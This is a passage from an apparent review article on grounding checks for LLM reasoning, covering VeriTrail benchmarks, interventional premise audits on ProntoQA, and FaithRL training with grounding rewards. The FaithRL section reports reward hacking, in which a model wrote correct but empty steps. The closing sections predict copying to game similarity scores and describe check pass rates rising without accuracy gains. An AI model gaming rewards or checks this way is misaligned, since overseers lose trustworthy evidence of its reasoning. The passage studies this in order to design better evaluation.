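| Method | Unsupported claims flagged (books / news) | Supported claims flagged (books / news) |
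|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stops after one negative verdict | 86.5% / 89.8% | 17.2% / 23.8% |
| VeriTrail, stops after three | 70.8% / 55.9% | 3.6% / 3.3% |
| Embedding retrieval, 15 passages | 69.8% / 57.5% | 16.7% / 9.5% |
| AlignScore, an entailment model | 61.5% / 55.1% | 26.4% / 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini with the whole source | 17.7% / 29.1% | 1.3% / 6.2% |

The three-verdict version caught about as many errors as embedding retrieval, with far fewer false alarms. When given the whole source, GPT-4.1 Mini accepted most of the unsupported claims. (The news collection didn't fit in its context window, so it received about 80% of the articles.) Newer models may read long sources better, which would weaken the case for retrieval.

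Metropolitansky and Larson also replaced VeriTrail's evidence selection with embeddings and kept the rest of the method the same, which is close to a direct test of the retrieval ceiling. On the book claims, with 15 retrieved texts at each stage, both versions caught 83.9% of the unsupported claims, but the share of supported claims wrongly flagged rose from 22.8% to 33.2% with embeddings. On the news claims, that share rose from 17.0% to 20.7%, and the embedding version caught slightly fewer unsupported claims.

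Better selection is expensive when it relies on GPT-4o. The one-verdict version of VeriTrail cost $0.90 per book claim and $1.22 per news claim with that model, compared with $0.12 and $0.04 for retrieving 15 passages and $1.65 and $2.41 for human annotation. Using DeepSeek-V3 instead reduced VeriTrail's cost to $0.06 and $0.12, so a cheaper model can remove most of the extra cost.

The wording of the question also had a large effect. In VeriTrail, the model is instructed to judge whether the evidence strongly implies the entire claim. Replacing this with a short true-or-false question reduced the share of unsupported news claims that VeriTrail caught from 89.8% to 42.9%, and reduced false alarms from 18.6% to 6.4%. Two studies that report results for "GPT-4o as a judge" may therefore have tested quite different checks.

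A judge can give several verdicts on the same claim. GPT-4o-mini gave only one earlier, which made it hard to compare with a similarity score. For VeriTrail, Metropolitansky and Larson sampled three verdicts and used the share that were "supported" as a score. VeriTrail's best version had AUROCs of 0.88 on the books and 0.87 on the news, compared with 0.81 and 0.76 for embedding retrieval. Three verdicts allow only four different scores, so the threshold can't be set very precisely.

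The mistakes they found are familiar ones:

- The model accepted that a character was eager to reunite with "her husband Harry", although the evidence mentioned the reunion and not a marriage.
- It accepted that NATO and its members had supplied weapons, although the evidence covered only the members.
- It rejected a correct claim about Nike's North American sales because it had selected the right line but missed the heading "North America" several lines above.
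- It used outside knowledge to classify Alphabet and Oracle as tech giants.

The first two steps stay close to the source and add something small. A judge should be much better than cosine similarity at catching these, but it clearly doesn't catch them all. The human labels cover only whether the final claims are supported, so they can't confirm that VeriTrail found the right stage for each error.

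### Changing a premise and running the model again

All these methods compare one text with another. In *Interventional Grounding Audits*, Nakamura (2026) instead changes a premise, reruns the model and checks whether the reasoning step changes.

The test uses ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems with made-up words such as "wumpus", and replaces one of these words with a new one. In the pump example, P1 could become "Every pump that fails inspection is zorped." If the model then writes "Pump A is zorped" instead of "Pump A is shut down", the step depends on P1. A program converts each conclusion to a standard form before comparing them, so small differences in phrasing don't count. The test also rewords the premise without changing its meaning, to check whether the wording alone affects the model's conclusion.

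Nakamura ran the audit on 50 problems with GPT-4o. ProntoQA lists the premises each step needs, so the results can be scored against those lists. Precision is the share of reported dependencies that are listed, and recall is the share of listed dependencies that the method finds.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.226 | 0.715 | 0.343 |
| Text comparison | 0.801 | 0.774 | 0.787 |
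| Interventional audit | 0.794 | 0.820 | 0.806 |

The self-consistency baseline runs the unchanged problem five times. If a step stays the same, the baseline counts every premise as one that the step depends on. It cannot tell premises apart, so beating it is not very impressive. The simpler text comparison scores 0.787, which is much closer to the audit's score and inside the audit's 95% confidence interval of 0.760 to 0.852. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the text comparison scored slightly higher than the audit, at 0.874 against 0.872. Most of the benefit seems to come from changing the premise, and little from the standard form.

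The 0.806 also leaves out cases that the program couldn't read or match. Counting those as failures lowers it to 0.703.

### The audit's blind spot

The audit missed 33 dependencies, all on premises that introduce an individual, such as "Alex is a wumpus". It would miss P2 for the same reason. To test P2, the program would replace "failed inspection" everywhere, which gives "Every pump that is zorped is shut down" and "Pump A is zorped." The new word still connects the two premises, so the model would still conclude that pump A is shut down, and the audit would wrongly report that the step doesn't depend on P2.

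Replacing the word only in P2 breaks the connection. This second test raises recall to about 0.90, but it also changes later steps that use P2 only indirectly. Nakamura filters out many of these changes by ignoring any that follow a change in the previous step. Together, the two tests and the filter reach an F1 of 0.819. The filter assumes that each step follows from the one before, so it wouldn't work unmodified for arguments with several branches.

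The blind spot also affects the study's most striking claim, that 33 of the 50 problems show "right answer, wrong reasoning" because at least one step didn't respond to a premise it needed. Every one of these cases involves a premise that introduces an individual, so I wouldn't take them as evidence of wrong reasoning. In one printed example, the main test doesn't detect that a step about Stella depends on "Stella is a bonkus", but the second test does.

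An earlier version of the study put this rate at 28%. Nakamura then corrected two programming errors and reran the models, which raised the rate to 66% and removed two other findings. All the raw outputs are public, so others can repeat the analysis.

### Dependence is not support

The audit and the similarity check measure different things. Suppose a model misreads P3 and concludes that pump B failed inspection. If someone replaces "pump B" with "pump C" in P3, the model may conclude that pump C failed. In that case, the step depends on P3 even though P3 doesn't support it.

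Conversely, a source can support a step that the model could have produced without it. For example, a model may state from memory that Canberra is the capital of Australia while reading a document that contains the same sentence. Changing the document might not change the answer.

So the audit can't replace an entailment check, but it can test process faithfulness. It would be useful when someone needs to know whether a model used a particular clause of a contract.

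Testing every premise this way would take too long. A 200-sentence source would need at least 200 new runs, or at least 600 with all three kinds of change. Embeddings could help narrow the test to a few premises, but this would miss a dependence on a sentence that looks unrelated. Ordinary prose is also harder to handle than ProntoQA, because one word can appear in many premises and the program has to detect when two differently worded conclusions mean the same thing.

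### Grounding scores as training rewards

A check that scores every step could also help train a model to write supported steps, but the model might instead learn an easier way to get a high score.

Nie and colleagues trained small reasoning models with FaithRL, a method that uses a classifier called HHEM-2.1 to judge whether the source supports each sentence of a reasoning trace. If the final answer is wrong, the whole trace gets a reward of −1. If it is right, each supported sentence gets 1 and each unsupported sentence gets −1. When the classifier finds an unsupported sentence, the program also cuts the trace there and has the model continue from the supported part, so that training can compare the bad version with a better one.

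On NewsQA, the share of unsupported sentences in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's traces fell from 21.0% to 7.5% when the answer was right, and from 40.6% to 13.9% when it was wrong. Qwen3-32B judged the sentences, not the classifier that had supplied the rewards. This is fairly good evidence that the trained model didn't just learn to exploit the classifier's errors, though the two judges could share weaknesses.

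When training rewarded only correct answers, the final answers became more faithful to the source, but the reasoning became less faithful.

Nie and colleagues did run into reward hacking, which is when a model gets a high reward without doing what its trainers wanted. It wrote steps that were correct but added nothing. To discourage this, they used embeddings to compare each sentence with the earlier ones in the trace. If its closest match has a cosine above 0.9 and the classifier accepts the sentence, the sentence counts as redundant. Its reward, before a separate penalty for repeated phrases, is

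$$R = \max(0,\; 1 - 0.2L)$$

where *L* is the number of times the trace has returned to that earlier sentence. The first return gets 0.8 and the fifth gets nothing.

Removing this penalty lowered the share of faithful final answers from 79.8% to 77.9%, averaged over five datasets. Removing the penalty for repeated phrases lowered it to 74.1%. Both penalties therefore made final answers more faithful, but these results don't measure how often the model wrote empty steps.

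The redundancy penalty compares steps with each other, not with the source. A model could therefore copy ten different source sentences once each and get the full reward for all of them, as long as it reached the right answer. It is unknown whether this happened in training, though requiring a right answer should discourage it somewhat.

A nearest-premise score would probably be easier to exploit than the classifier. An exact copy of a source sentence has a cosine of 1.00, while a sound deduction may score much lower, so training on this score would reward copying and discourage deduction. These predictions are based on how the score works, not on measurements.

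If the reward were an average, copying would also hide bad steps. The earlier ten-step chain, with nine cosines of 0.90 and one of 0.20, has a mean of 0.83. Adding ten copied sentences raises it to

$$\frac{8.3 + 10}{20} = 0.915$$

The bad step is still there. Using the minimum would prevent this trick, but it would still reward wording close to the source's, so a false near copy like step (e) could score higher than a true deduction.

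Results from VeriCoT, a logic-based check, suggest that a model's reasoning can pass a check more often without its answers becoming more accurate. When Claude revised its reasoning on ProofWriter using VeriCoT's feedback, the share of verified chains rose from 45.2% to 60.6%, but the share of correct answers fell slightly, from 75.8% to 73.7%. In a later training experiment on BioASQ, a round that rewarded verified chains raised the pass rate from 22.9% to 26.8%, while accuracy went from 79.7% to 79.4%. The revised reasoning may have been better supported, but the higher pass rate can't establish that by itself, because the model was revising, or training, to pass the same check.

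Anyone who trains on a grounding score should use a different check for evaluation, as Nie and colleagues did, and have people read a sample of the traces. It would also help to count the steps that copy the source word for word and the steps that deduce something new. If the score rises because there are more copied steps and fewer deductions, the model has mostly learned to quote.
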